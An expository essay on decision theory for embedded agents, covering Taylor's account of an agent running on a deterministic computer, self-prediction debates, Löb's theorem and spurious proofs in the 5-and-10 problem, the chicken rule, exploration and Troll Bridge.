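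In the termite version, the damage would cost $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wants $1,000. After receiving the letter, Taylor's agent and the evidential agent both compare a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pay.

The two policies can be compared by their expected losses before any letter arrives, where *p* is the chance of termites. An agent that would pay gets the letter only when its house is sound, so its expected loss is 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). An agent that would refuse gets the letter only when it has termites, and its expected loss is 1,000,000*p*. If *p* is 0.4 per cent, being disposed to pay costs 996 dollars on average and doesn't prevent termites. Among people holding letters, those who pay are much better off, but only because the blackmailer chooses whom to write to.

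A functional agent refuses, as a causal agent does, but for a different reason. On Yudkowsky and Soares's analysis, it recognises that its response to the letter affects whether the letter comes, but not whether the house is infested. Taylor's agent could reach the same decision using her rule if it chose its policy before the letter came and compared expected losses. Its mistake, if it makes one, is therefore waiting until the letter arrives to choose.

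### Paying after the coin has fallen

Counterfactual mugging raises the same difficulty about timing. Before the toss, Taylor's agent would commit to paying, but it refuses once it sees heads. Because the prediction comes before the toss in her version, it still matches the agent's choice after heads, much as C′ matches C. By then no reward depends on the match, whereas in the twin case the match adds 9 to the reward of an agent that cooperates.

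Other theories keep the tails branch, with its million dollars, in the calculation. The algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory* doesn't explicitly update its beliefs on what it has observed. It chooses the output that is best across all the ways the world might run, so it still counts the million after seeing heads, and pays. MacDermott and colleagues call this property updatelessness. In their formula for functional decision theory, the agent evaluates a decision rule without conditioning on its observations. In a variant of Newcomb's problem that they consider, a predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box only if she predicts that the agent will leave another thousand behind after seeing the million. The functional agent leaves the thousand, which they attribute to updatelessness rather than to the theory's logical notion of causality. A causal agent that ignored its observations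 in the same way would also leave the thousand.

This suggests that Taylor could remove the inconsistency by having her agent rank policies from the standpoint it had before it observed anything. She instead looks for the solution in personal identity, by giving up the assumption of a single linear lifetime, which she calls closed individualism. She had not explored the alternatives when she posted.

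As it stands, her agent would buy a circuit before the prediction that forces C to output "pay" on heads. If the coin then came up heads, the agent would wish it could remove the circuit.

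## Can an agent choose freely if its computer is deterministic?

Taylor's derivation assumes that the agent could choose either bill. But C's fixed rules determine its output, and if that output always equals the agent's action, the rules seem to determine the action too. Taylor answers by distinguishing predictions that an agent can refute whenever it likes from its belief that it runs on C.

### Predictions the agent can refute at will

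An agent that believes "I will pick up the 10" can make that statement false by picking up the 5. The statement may still turn out to be true, but it can't be a law in Taylor's sense, because a law has to hold whatever policy the agent adopts.

Taylor then replaces the named action with a computable function *f*, one that a program can evaluate to get an action. The statement becomes "I will take action *f*()". The agent computes *f*, sees that it returns "pick up the 10", and picks up the 5. The agent can do the same with a more complicated function, as long as it can compute the function before it has to act. Taylor concludes that no known, computable function necessarily determines what the agent does.

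Taylor aims her argument only at a strong, naive form of determinism, in which a known computable function fixes your action. One reader pointed out that ordinary determinism claims only that *some* computable function does. You may never find out which one, and perhaps nothing smaller than the universe could run it. Taylor's argument does not count against this weaker view.

In *Comments on A critical agential account of free will, causation, and physics*, Chris Leong doubts that this kind of refutation is worth much. Suppose you believe that a box contains a pear. You would refute that belief if you looked inside and saw an apple. You could also refute it without looking if a reliable oracle told you that you would see an apple if you looked, because looking doesn't change the contents. Picking up a bill is different, because you would see yourself take the 5 if you took it, but you learn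 nothing from that about the case in which you take the 10.

Leong is right that the argument can't show that "I will pick up the 10" is false. But Taylor needs only the weaker conclusion that the statement would be false under one of the policies open to the agent. That follows if the agent has more than one policy open to it, which a determinist may deny.

### Why the agent can't contradict C

"I effectively run on C" also implies that the agent's action at time *t* equals C's output. But the agent believes that C's output varies with its selection, whereas *f*() has the same value whatever the agent does. To make its action differ from C's output, the agent would have to learn before *t* what C will output at *t*, and then select something else.

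It might try to do this by simulating C. C may never halt, so the agent picks a time *t* and simulates C for *t* steps. Taylor observes that by the time the simulation finishes, *t* has passed. The agent can still react to what it learned, but only after *t*, so its reaction doesn't conflict with what C output at *t*.

For example, suppose the agent must choose a bill at step 1,000 and starts simulating C at step 0. Each simulated step takes ten of C's own steps, so when the choice is due, the simulation has only reached step 100. The simulated C is also running a simulation of C, which has only reached step 10. Even if simulating a step took no longer than performing it, the simulation would reach step 1,000 only when C did, and the agent would have no time to read the result and choose the other bill.

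Taylor's argument applies only to an agent that has to run C to learn what C will output. Some programs have a shortcut. If a program counts to a million and then outputs "pick up the 10", anyone who reads it can see how it ends without doing the counting. The agent at the table may have a shortcut too. It knows that it chooses the larger reward and that 10 is more than 5, so it might prove what C will output long before C outputs it.

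### A faster machine that displays its prediction

A machine much faster than C could avoid the delay. Taylor imagines one that runs a copy of C and shows the result to the agent before *t*. But the agent's action may depend on what it sees. To predict the action, the machine has to give the copy the same display it will give the agent, so it has to choose a display before it has computed what the agent will do.

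With two bills, the display reads either "5" or "10". An agent can respond to it in four ways:

| Response | Shown "5", the agent takes | Shown "10", the agent takes | Accurate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 5 | the 5 | the 5 | one ("5") |
| Always take the 10 | the 10 | the 10 | one ("10") |
| Obey the display | the 5 | the 10 | two ("5" and "10") |
| Do the opposite | the 10 | the 5 | none |

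The machine can try both displays on the copy and look for one that comes true. It will find one if the agent responds in any of the first three ways, but if the agent does the opposite of what the display predicts, neither display comes true, however fast the machine is. With *n* bills there are *nⁿ* possible responses, and (*n* − 1)*ⁿ* of them allow no accurate display. That is 1 in 4 for two bills and 8 in 27 for three.

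An agent that does the opposite of whatever prediction it is shown is still deterministic. If the machine displays "5", the agent will take the $10, so the machine can write "10" on a hidden slip of paper and be right. The machine fails only when it has to show the agent the same prediction it is judged on.

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell (2019) describes such a person, Bob, who is one of the subjects of a machine that predicts people's actions with 99 per cent accuracy. If Bob is shown that he has at least a 50 per cent chance of doing something, he doesn't do it, and if he is shown a lower chance, he does. The machine predicts him well as long as he doesn't see the prediction. Giving a percentage instead of a yes or no doesn't help, because Bob acts against any percentage he sees. The machine could succeed if Bob used chance. If he took the 10 with probability 1 − *p*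 on seeing a forecast of *p* that he would take it, a forecast of one half would be correct. Askell sets such agents aside.

Askell traces the puzzle to three assumptions that can't all be true:

- **Prediction:** some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
- **Rebellion:** some process, when given a prediction of its behaviour, always does something else.
- **Co-implementation:** the rebel can run with the predictor as its source of predictions.

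People usually give up one of the first two. The halting problem, which shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will halt, counts against a version of Prediction. The grandfather paradox counts against a version of Rebellion, since a time traveller can't kill his grandfather. In Bob's case, Askell is inclined to give up Prediction. It isn't very surprising that accurate prediction can fail when the prediction influences what it predicts.

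An agent that always takes the 10 can see an accurate "10" on the display, know what it is about to do, and do it. So Taylor's conclusion that an agent can't know its action before taking it is too strong. But the display can't be guaranteed to be accurate if the agent is free to adopt any of the four responses. An agent that is free to do the opposite of what the display shows can refute "this display always shows what I will do" as easily as "I will take action *f*()". In reply to a reader, Taylor makes the more careful claim that perfect predictors are compatible with free choice as long as the agent can't observe their predictions.

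The responses also lead to different payoffs. The display doesn't change the value of either bill, so an agent that wants money should always take the 10. The rebel gets only 5 if the machine shows it "10". The obedient agent gets whichever amount the machine displays, so either prediction would be accurate.

*On decision-prediction fixed points* gives a human example of obedience. People who think they are competent may believe they can improve, and so they do, while people who think they are incompetent may stop trying and get worse. The post suggests that each pair of belief and decision is in some way both true and rational. In the 5-and-10 problem, the prediction would be true whether the agent obeyed a display of "5" or "10", but obeying "5" would cost the agent 5 dollars.

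### The objection from outside

Several readers of Taylor's posts thought that none of this made the agent free. One argued that a perfect predictor would know what your algorithm does before you existed, so all you could do was find out afterwards. Another said that an agent unable to predict itself has only the illusion of free will. On this view, third-person facts override first-person impressions, so an agent can feel free without being free.

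Taylor replied that the two descriptions belong to different standpoints. An outside predictor should regard the action as determined, but it doesn't follow that the agent should. At the moment of choice, the agent never finds that it tried to take the 5 and C stopped it. She compared the disagreement to special relativity, in which two observers can assign different speeds to the same object and both be right. Her other example was her own post. A few days before writing it, she believed it was not yet determined whether she would. Afterwards she believed it was determined, and she took both beliefs to be true.

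Her critic objected that relativity makes some quantities depend on the observer but leaves others, such as the speed of light, the same for everyone, so Taylor needed a separate reason to think that determinism depends on the observer. The critic also argued that if determinism is true, the earlier belief about the post was false. Taylor agreed that "determined" was a confusing word in the example and replaced it with "already happened". That makes the example true, but a determinist can accept it too, since nobody thinks that the post had been written before she wrote it.

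The critic is right in one respect. Taylor's argument about simulation concerns what the agent can find out, but an output can be fixed even if no one can find it out. Suppose C's program, tape and input determine that it will output "pick up the 10". "I run on C" implies that C would have output "pick up the 5" if the agent had selected the 5. For that to be true, something about C would have had to be different. This difficulty remains even though the agent is too slow to notice it.

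Taylor has a good answer to the practical worry, though. The first reader claimed that agents who think their actions are undetermined will wrongly take both boxes in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can't see whether the predictor has put in the million. Taylor replied that her agent takes one box because it believes that doing so brings 1,000,000 dollars and that taking both brings 1,000. Similarly, the agent with the two bills needs only its beliefs about what each selection brings. Learning that C's output is already fixed, without learning what it is, would give the agent no reason to prefer the 5.

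Leong suggested describing a related formal model of Taylor's more modestly, by saying that the agent models its situation *as though* it had free will. People may round numbers to make a calculation easier without believing the true values are whole numbers. Similarly, an agent could list both bills as options without believing anything about metaphysics. This would be enough for the derivation about the bills, but Taylor wants more because she uses free action to explain what physical laws mean.

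### Agency or counterfactuals?

Leong's comments address that larger ambition, though he stopped reading before reaching Taylor's discussion of the computer. Taylor argues that a theory is falsifiable only if some agent is able to falsify it, and that "able" implies freedom. Leong replies that agents in a deterministic world can still refute theories. They can drop two different weights, see them land together, and so refute the theory that heavier objects fall faster.

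He agrees that something more is needed for experiments that nobody runs, but he thinks counterfactuals can supply it. It is enough to say "if I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false", without adding "and I could have run it".

Taylor answered that the two formulations seem pretty much equivalent, because two theories conflict only if they differ about some possible situation, and finding that situation involves choice. If all swans are white under one theory and a certain lake has black ones under another, a scientist has to choose to look at that lake to test them. Leong maintained that the formulations differ, because in his version the scientist's path may have been fixed from the start and the experiment may never have been possible.

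If the agent takes the 10, Leong can therefore say "if it had taken the 5, it would have received 5" without saying that it could have taken the 5. But he then needs to explain what makes a counterfactual true. He thinks counterfactuals make sense only from within a counterfactual perspective, since any attempt to explain them ends up using them. *The Nature of Counterfactuals* argues that this circularity is tolerable and may be no worse than resting on a claim that has no justification at all. He later admitted in *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* that he hadn't known how to apply the idea, because he didn't know how to work with a circular theory of knowledge.

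Taylor's account seems open to the same charge, because her definition of running on C mentions what the agent *would* observe under policies it *could* adopt. She takes "could" as basic, while Leong accepts circularity. Neither approach gives the agent a way to decide which counterfactuals about the bills to believe, but Taylor's does give it a way to test the ones it has.

### Can a deliberating agent predict itself?

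Philosophers have long argued about whether agents can predict their own choices while making them. Isaac Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) separates two versions of this claim. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent doesn't assign a probability of zero or one to any of its options. The strong thesis, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defended, is that it assigns them no probabilities at all.

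Both men argued from betting. Suppose that someone offers the agent a ticket for 99 cents that pays 1 dollar if it takes the 10. It now has four options:

| | Take the 10 | Take the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | 10.01 | 4.01 |
| Refuse the ticket | 10.00 | 5.00 |

At any price below a dollar, the agent does best by buying the ticket and taking the 10. If the price an agent will pay measures its confidence, the agent must be certain that it will take the 10. Levi also held that you can't choose an option that you are certain you won't take. Taking the 5 is then not an option, so the advice to take the 10 rules nothing out. Since the same would happen in every choice, Levi concluded that the agent shouldn't assign probabilities to its own choices.

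In Spohn's version, the agent's willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain, not on the odds. Suppose a ticket costs 10 dollars and pays 16 if the agent takes the 5. The agent gains 6 from the ticket, so taking the 5 brings 11 in total and beats taking the 10. A ticket at the same odds that costs 5 and pays 8 brings the total to only 8, so the agent refuses it. We therefore can't infer a probability from the odds the agent accepts.

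Rabinowicz objects that Levi's agent shows only that it is willing to buy the ticket *and* take the 10. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that such doubts don't apply here, because the agent controls both whether it buys the ticket and which bill it takes. If it can only bet on which bill it will take, and can't choose the bill, it isn't deliberating about the bills.

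Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no ordinary betting rates for its options, but he concludes that betting is a bad way to measure this sort of probability. Offering a bet on an action gives the agent a new motive, which changes how likely the action is. The probability may still exist. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, similarly blames Levi's result on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

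In his reply, Levi grants that agents can assign such probabilities without incoherence, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Rabinowicz thinks they can be useful. An agent that thinks it is unlikely to take an unattractive option can save effort by thinking less about it. The probabilities can also explain why some agents waver, since leaning towards either of two acts may be evidence that the other would be better. Such an agent is like the rebel in front of the display, except that the prediction is its own inclination.

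Another worry is that an agent might treat "I will probably take the 5" as a reason to take the 5. Joyce agrees that this would be a fallacy but, in a passage Askell quotes, points out that an act's probability plays no part in calculating its expected value. Askell adds the exception that if Bob enjoys defying predictions, what he expects himself to do can reasonably affect what he does.

Joyce holds that an agent's beliefs about its own decisions are self-fulfilling. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he says that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. They are then like the obedient agent, for whom either prediction would come true, except that they can choose the prediction and have a good reason to choose "10".

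Later work has mostly looked for a role for self-prediction. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek (2016) rebuts many of the main arguments against self-prediction and suggests several uses for it. In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, White (2020) also rejects a complete ban on it, but limits its role by arguing that what you ought to do if you were fully rational and strong-willed keeps some weight even when you predict that you will fall short.

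Taylor's rule can do without these probabilities, since it compares only what each selection implies. Evidential theory might seem to need them, because it divides by the probability of the action. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could have the conditional probabilities and leave the others blank. The blanks can fill themselves in, though, as he also notes. Suppose that the hand grips the 10 only 95 per cent of the time, and that the agent thinks there is a 1 in 21 chance that it took the 10 if it doesn't receive 10. Let *x* be the probability that it takes the 10 and *y* the probability that it receives 10. Since it can receive 10 only by taking the 10,

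*y* = 0.95*x* and *x* = *y* + (1 − *y*)/21.

The only solution is *x* = 1/2, so the agent's conditional probabilities determine the probability it assigns to its own choice. If the hand never slips, both equations reduce to *x* = *y*, which does not determine *x*.

Rabinowicz and Joyce's position suits an agent that can read C's log. If the log shows that C took the 10 in 999 of the last 1,000 choices, the agent has good evidence about what it will do next, and starting to deliberate doesn't weaken that evidence. It can be 99.9 per cent sure of taking the 10 and still calculate what it would get by taking the 5. If it becomes completely certain of taking the 10, the evidential calculation for the 5 again gives 0/0.

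## What goes wrong if the agent can prove what its computer will output?

C is too slow to simulate itself before the choice is due, but an agent that knows C's program might still prove what C will output. The agent might prove that C will output "pick up the 5", and then take the 5 because of the proof. A proof that C will output "pick up the 10" seems harmless.

### An agent that searches for proofs

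Demski and Garrabrant use two short programs, the universe U and the agent A, to show how this can happen. Each program can refer to the source code of both, because a program can contain a complete description of itself.

```
U:  if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

A:  for a long but limited time, look for a proof of a sentence
    "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y",
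    where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

U pays out whatever A takes. A searches for a proof that the 5 pays more than the 10, and takes the 10 unless it finds one. If A searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the 5, even though the 5 pays less.

### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A number can encode a proof, so PA can express claims about its own proofs. Let □P be the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a PA proof of P", and let PA ⊢ P mean that PA does in fact prove P. The theorem, as Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states it, is:

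if PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

In words, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. So PA can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it can also prove. This is surprising because most of us believe that whatever PA proves is true, and so would accept □P → P for every sentence P.

A short argument for the theorem uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and add "not P" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system can prove that PA does not prove P. But if PA doesn't prove P, adding "not P" to PA can't produce a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means that "not P" contradicts PA, so PA proves P.

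### How the agent comes to take the 5

Let P be the sentence "if A takes the 5, U returns 5, and if A takes the 10, U returns 0".

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. A then finds a proof with *x* = 5 and *y* = 0.
3. Since 5 is greater than 0, A takes the 5.
4. U returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
5. A doesn't take the 10. The second half of P is a material conditional whose "if" part is false, so it is true too.
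6. Therefore, if PA proves P, then P is true. This reasoning needs only the source code and some elementary logic, so PA can carry it out, and PA ⊢ (□P → P).
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. A finds the proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It contains no mistake, and P is true. PA can also prove "if A takes the 10, U returns 10" from U's code alone. Together, the two results about the 10 imply only that A does not take it, so they don't contradict each other. More thought won't help A, and since A never takes the 10, it never sees what U would have returned if it had.

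The error in A's rule is hard to see because the rule looks like a comparison of rewards. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* gives a clearer example, in which an agent can drink coffee or kill itself. The agent kills itself if it can prove that it will, and drinks coffee otherwise. Such a proof would make it kill itself, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. In this example, a proof that you will do something is obviously no reason to do it.

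Self-fulfilling proofs can also be useful. Levine describes two programs in a prisoner's dilemma, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Both cooperate, even though it seems that each would wait forever for the other. A proof that both cooperate would lead both to cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The same theorem leads to a bad outcome for A because A follows a different rule.

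### What the proof assumes about the search

Step 2 goes from "a proof exists" to "A finds it", which holds only if A searches for long enough. For a limited search, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem about proofs up to a given length, which Andrew Critch has supplied. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of P may have to be than the proof of □P → P. So there is no general formula for how long an agent like A can search before it starts to take the 5.

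The argument also relies on a rule that lets a proof move A only towards the 5, which Demski and Garrabrant admit is how they "slightly cheated". A fairer agent would look for any proof about what both bills pay and act on the first one it found. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the 10, because U is so simple that the proof of the correct payoffs is very short.

That protection disappears in a more complicated world. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev describes an agent that receives a proof from another program and, if the proof is valid, takes the action it shows to be best. The first action pays 5 and the second pays 10. The other program searches for a proof that the first action is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. Slepnev then adds a long computation that the universe must run before it pays the 10. A proof that the second action is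 best has to include that computation, so it becomes longer, while the spurious proof stays about the same length. An agent that tries short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first. If the long computation led to a payment of 0 instead, the first action would be best, but the agent might still choose it because of the spurious proof.

According to *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014), an agent reaches the spurious conclusion only if it knows that it would find a proof of "if I take the 10, I get 0", if one exists, before any proof that gives the 10 another value. Without some such requirement, an agent could use the same argument to prove that it takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

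Benson-Tilsen then analyzes an agent with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given statement has a proof. For each action, the agent goes through the possible rewards in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove the action would yield. He shows that this reward is always either the true one or the first on the list. If the agent can prove that an action would yield a false reward, then PA proves that the agent won't take that action, so every reward is provable for it, including the first.

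His theorem gives the following results for the two bills if the possible rewards are 0, 5 and 10 and the agent takes the 10 in a tie:

| First reward tried for the 5 | 0 tried first for the 10 | 5 tried first for the 10 | 10 tried first for the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 |
| 5 | takes the 5 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 |
| 10 | takes the 5 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 |

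For example, suppose the first value the agent tries is 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5. If PA proved that the agent won't take the 10, the agent would assign 0 to the 10 and at least 5 to the 5, so it wouldn't take the 10. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent won't take the 10, and the agent takes the 5. It makes this mistake in only two of the nine cases, but a designer who considered only the bills would have no reason to avoid those two.

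### The same problem for C

Taylor's agent has a route to the same trouble through its belief that it runs on C. Suppose it becomes assured, by a proof or otherwise, that C will output "pick up the 5". It can then reason:

1. If I select the 10, C outputs "pick up the 10".
2. C outputs "pick up the 5".
3. C sends only one signal at a time.
4. Therefore, if I select the 10, there is a contradiction.

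Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent can now derive both "if I select the 10, I get 1,000,000" and "if I select the 10, I get 0".

What happens next depends on how the agent uses these results. In her later formal model of the problem, Taylor considers an agent that maximises the reward it can guarantee. It seems to this agent that selecting the 10 guarantees any sum it likes, so it takes the 10, and the assurance was false. She contrasts it with an agent that is put off by the worst outcome it can derive. That agent takes the 5, which makes the assurance true. The same reasoning covers an assurance about the 10:

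| How the agent chooses | Assured that C outputs "pick up the 5" | Assured that C outputs "pick up the 10" |
|---|---|---|
| By the best reward it can guarantee | Takes the 10 and refutes the assurance | Takes the 5 and refutes the assurance |
| By avoiding the worst provable outcome | Takes the 5 and confirms the assurance | Takes the 10 and confirms the assurance |

The first agent would make either assurance false by its action, so a reasoner that proves only truths will never give it either one. This protects it from the spurious proof. The second agent is vulnerable to whichever assurance it receives.

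Taylor's original rule doesn't determine which of these agents hers is, because once the agent is certain that C outputs "pick up the 5", its beliefs imply every reward for selecting the 10. After publishing her discussion of the two bills, she added a note saying that her theory closely resembles the proof-searching ones and by default has the same problem with spurious counterfactuals. The derivation from selection to output to bill is therefore useful only while the agent can't prove which output C will send. She also gives a remedy in the note, which is for the agent to take an action it has proved it won't take.

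### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed this remedy, and Slepnev set it out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. People call it playing chicken with the universe. The agent again has an oracle that tells it what a formal system such as PA can prove, and it proceeds as follows:

1. If the system proves that I will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a reward that the system proves will follow from it.
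3. Take the action with the highest reward.

Slepnev applies the procedure to Newcomb's problem, but his argument also works for the bills. The system can prove from the universe's code that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 10. If it also proved that the 10 pays 0, it would have proved that the agent doesn't take the 10, because the 10 can't pay both 0 and 10. But by step 1, the agent would then take the 10, so the system would have proved something false. So if everything the system proves is true, it proves no false reward for either bill, and the agent takes the 10 because it pays more.

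Step 1 works, and the agent never has to carry out its threat, because a sound system can't prove that the agent will avoid an action when such a proof would make the agent take it. The system can't prove that the agent is safe from spurious proofs, because the argument for this assumes that the system is sound, which the system can't prove about itself. Someone outside the system can assume that it is sound and predict that the agent takes the 10.

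Fixing the search order is another form of the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen shows that if the designer doesn't know the rewards beforehand, only one kind of order guarantees the best result. For every action, the agent must first try a value at least as high as any possible reward. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, the agent would then assign that high value to the action and favour it. He later extended the result to any agent that always reaches a decision, whatever its oracle reports. Taylor points out that her agent, which maximises guaranteed reward, belongs to the same family.

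Benson-Tilsen is not happy with the rule, because an agent that follows it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own source code. The rule also needs an oracle that no Turing machine can have, and Taylor models C as a Turing machine. A real agent could search for proofs only up to some limit, and Slepnev objects that nothing in the universe's program determines what the limit should be.

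The chicken rule has some appeal for Taylor, though, because she already holds that an agent can refute any prediction of its action that it sees in time. The rule makes refuting such predictions the agent's policy. The drawback is that an agent which always takes the 10 can no longer prove this simple fact about itself.

### Avoiding the comparison

Under the criterion that Fallenstein discusses, an agent doesn't compare the bills. It takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves a fixed goal, which here is again a reward of at least 7. If the agent proved that taking the 5 achieves this goal, it would take the 5 and receive only 5, which would make the proof's conclusion false. A sound system can't contain such a proof. The agent can prove that taking the 10 achieves the goal, so it takes the 10.

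This works because 7 lies between 5 and 10. If the goal were a reward of at least 4, either bill would meet it, and the agent might take the 5. If the goal were at least 12, the agent could not prove that either bill meets it. Whoever sets the goal has to know roughly how much the better option is worth, which is most of what the agent was supposed to learn by comparing the options.

Löb's theorem causes another difficulty for agents that must prove that their actions meet a criterion. Such an agent can't generally prove that whatever its system proves is true, so it has trouble justifying trust in a later version of itself that reasons in the same way. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes the theorem as a serious obstacle for researchers who wanted such agents to keep their properties over time. Agents that reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle.

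A third approach removes the agent's knowledge of its own code from the comparison. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the agent imagine, for each bill, a copy of itself that takes that bill when this decision comes up, and then ask which copy does best. Both copies are possible, and the comparison gives 5 for one and 10 for the other. A commenter replied that this solves the problem by restoring the separation between the decision process and everything else.

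Substituting a computer that takes an action by fiat works well when one arm chooses between two bills, but it causes a problem when there is a second computer. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a copy that defects by fiat no longer has the same program as the other computer, C′. The agent would conclude that C′ will act as before, and would therefore defect. Benson-Tilsen considers a similar comparison between policies and agrees that it gives correct values, but he wants to study agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves.

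### Can uncertain hardware prevent the proof?

People often object that no agent is ever certain of its action. Even if it knows C's program perfectly, a wire can fail or a cosmic ray can flip a bit, so the probability of taking either bill is never exactly zero.

Demski and Garrabrant reply first that the proof often survives. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that it faces the ordinary problem, it can have the usual trouble inside that 95 per cent. Some arithmetic shows how little the other 5 per cent helps. Suppose that the agent uses the spurious values, 5 and 0, if all is well, and that if something has gone wrong, the 10 is worth *d* dollars more than the 5. The lead of the 5 is then

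0.95 × (5 − 0) − 0.05*d* = 4.75 − 0.05*d*.

The agent takes the 10 only if *d* is more than 95 dollars. With a 5 and a 10 on the table, *d* can't be more than 10.

Their second reply is that uncertainty can give the agent an answer, but not necessarily a sensible one. In their example, which resembles the earlier choice between 1 dollar and 100 dollars, an agent avoids the right-hand path because it expects to go that way only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits.

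At the table, suppose that C is programmed to take the 5, but one time in a million a fault makes it send "pick up the 10". The same fault makes the arm thrash about, so the average reward is then only 1. The agent should expect 5 given that it takes the 5, and 1 given that it takes the 10, because in its experience the arm malfunctions whenever it takes the 10. Both figures are correct as conditional expectations, and the agent keeps taking the 5.

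Taylor separates what the agent selects from what C outputs, but this helps here only if the agent can also consider *selecting* the 10 on working hardware. If it has proved that it won't do so, it runs into the same contradiction.

### Learning from actions the agent doesn't take

If an agent is certain which bill it will take, it gives taking the other bill probability zero, so any probability conditional on taking that other bill is 0/0, which is undefined. Even if a framework allows such a conditional probability to have a value, the agent's other probabilities don't determine that value, so it can be absurd.

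*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that such a value can also last. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that prices sentences like stocks, so that no efficient trader with limited risk can make unlimited profit against it. Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth in this market and bets that the 5 would pay 5 if the agent took it, and that the 10 would pay less than 5. The prices follow these bets, so the agent takes the 5. The first bet is right and the second is void because the agent didn't take the 10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same next time.

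A comment under the post adds that the difficulty goes away in this particular case if the reasoner is logically consistent and gives probability 1 to everything already proved. The post uses the bills as a stand-in for harder problems, in which the agent can't prove what its actions will lead to and so has to generalise from experience.

The usual remedy in those problems is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent takes each action at random with some small probability ε. It then occasionally takes the 10, sees that it pays 10, and comes to prefer it. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary choices. To prevent this, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

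Exploration costs the agent money even after it has learned what each bill is worth. If it takes the 5 at random once in every hundred choices, it loses an average of 5 cents per choice. That loss is small, but an agent that makes thousands of decisions will also occasionally try a disastrous option.

Exploration can also mislead the agent, because it shows what happens when the agent takes an action *unpredictably*. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. An unpredictable, one-off theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer would reject an applicant who was the sort of person who steals. Similarly, an exploring agent in a prisoner's dilemma may find that it benefits from random defections, because an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it can't foresee them. The agent learns to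 defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up worse off.

None of this affects the plain 5-and-10 problem, where the reward doesn't depend on why the agent took the bill. Exploration solves that problem for an agent that faces it repeatedly, but an agent that faces it only once has no earlier attempts to learn from.

### Troll Bridge

The strongest objection to the chicken rule comes from *Troll Bridge*, which describes a problem where the reward depends on why the agent acts. Most of the ideas in it are Sam Eisenstat's. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying on its own side. A troll blows up the bridge, giving the agent −10, if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason".

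In the version that bears most directly on the chicken rule, the agent has probabilities and gives probability 1 to anything it can prove. If it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses. If it gives not crossing a probability of zero, it doesn't cross. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected reward and stays put in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first clause. The agent can reason:

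1. Suppose I can prove that crossing brings −10, and suppose I cross.
2. The expected reward of crossing is then −10, which is less than 0, so I can't be crossing for the expected reward.
3. So I must be crossing because of the chicken rule.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.

If the agent can prove that crossing brings −10, then crossing does bring −10. The agent can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that crossing brings −10. It becomes certain of that outcome and never crosses.

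The agent would give up the 10 even if it stood to lose only 0.000001 in the explosion. A sensible agent might worry that its logic is faulty and weigh that small risk against the reward, but this one is certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses. Yet if it crossed because it expected to gain, the troll would not blow up the bridge.

The same thing can happen with the bills. Suppose a troll under the table tears up the 10 only if the agent takes it because of the chicken rule. The agent breaks ties in favour of the 5. If it could prove that taking the 10 brings 0, it would never take the 10 for the expected reward, since the 5 is worth more. It could take the 10 only because of the chicken rule, and then the troll would tear up the bill and the agent would get 0. So by Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that taking the 10 brings 0, and it takes the 5.

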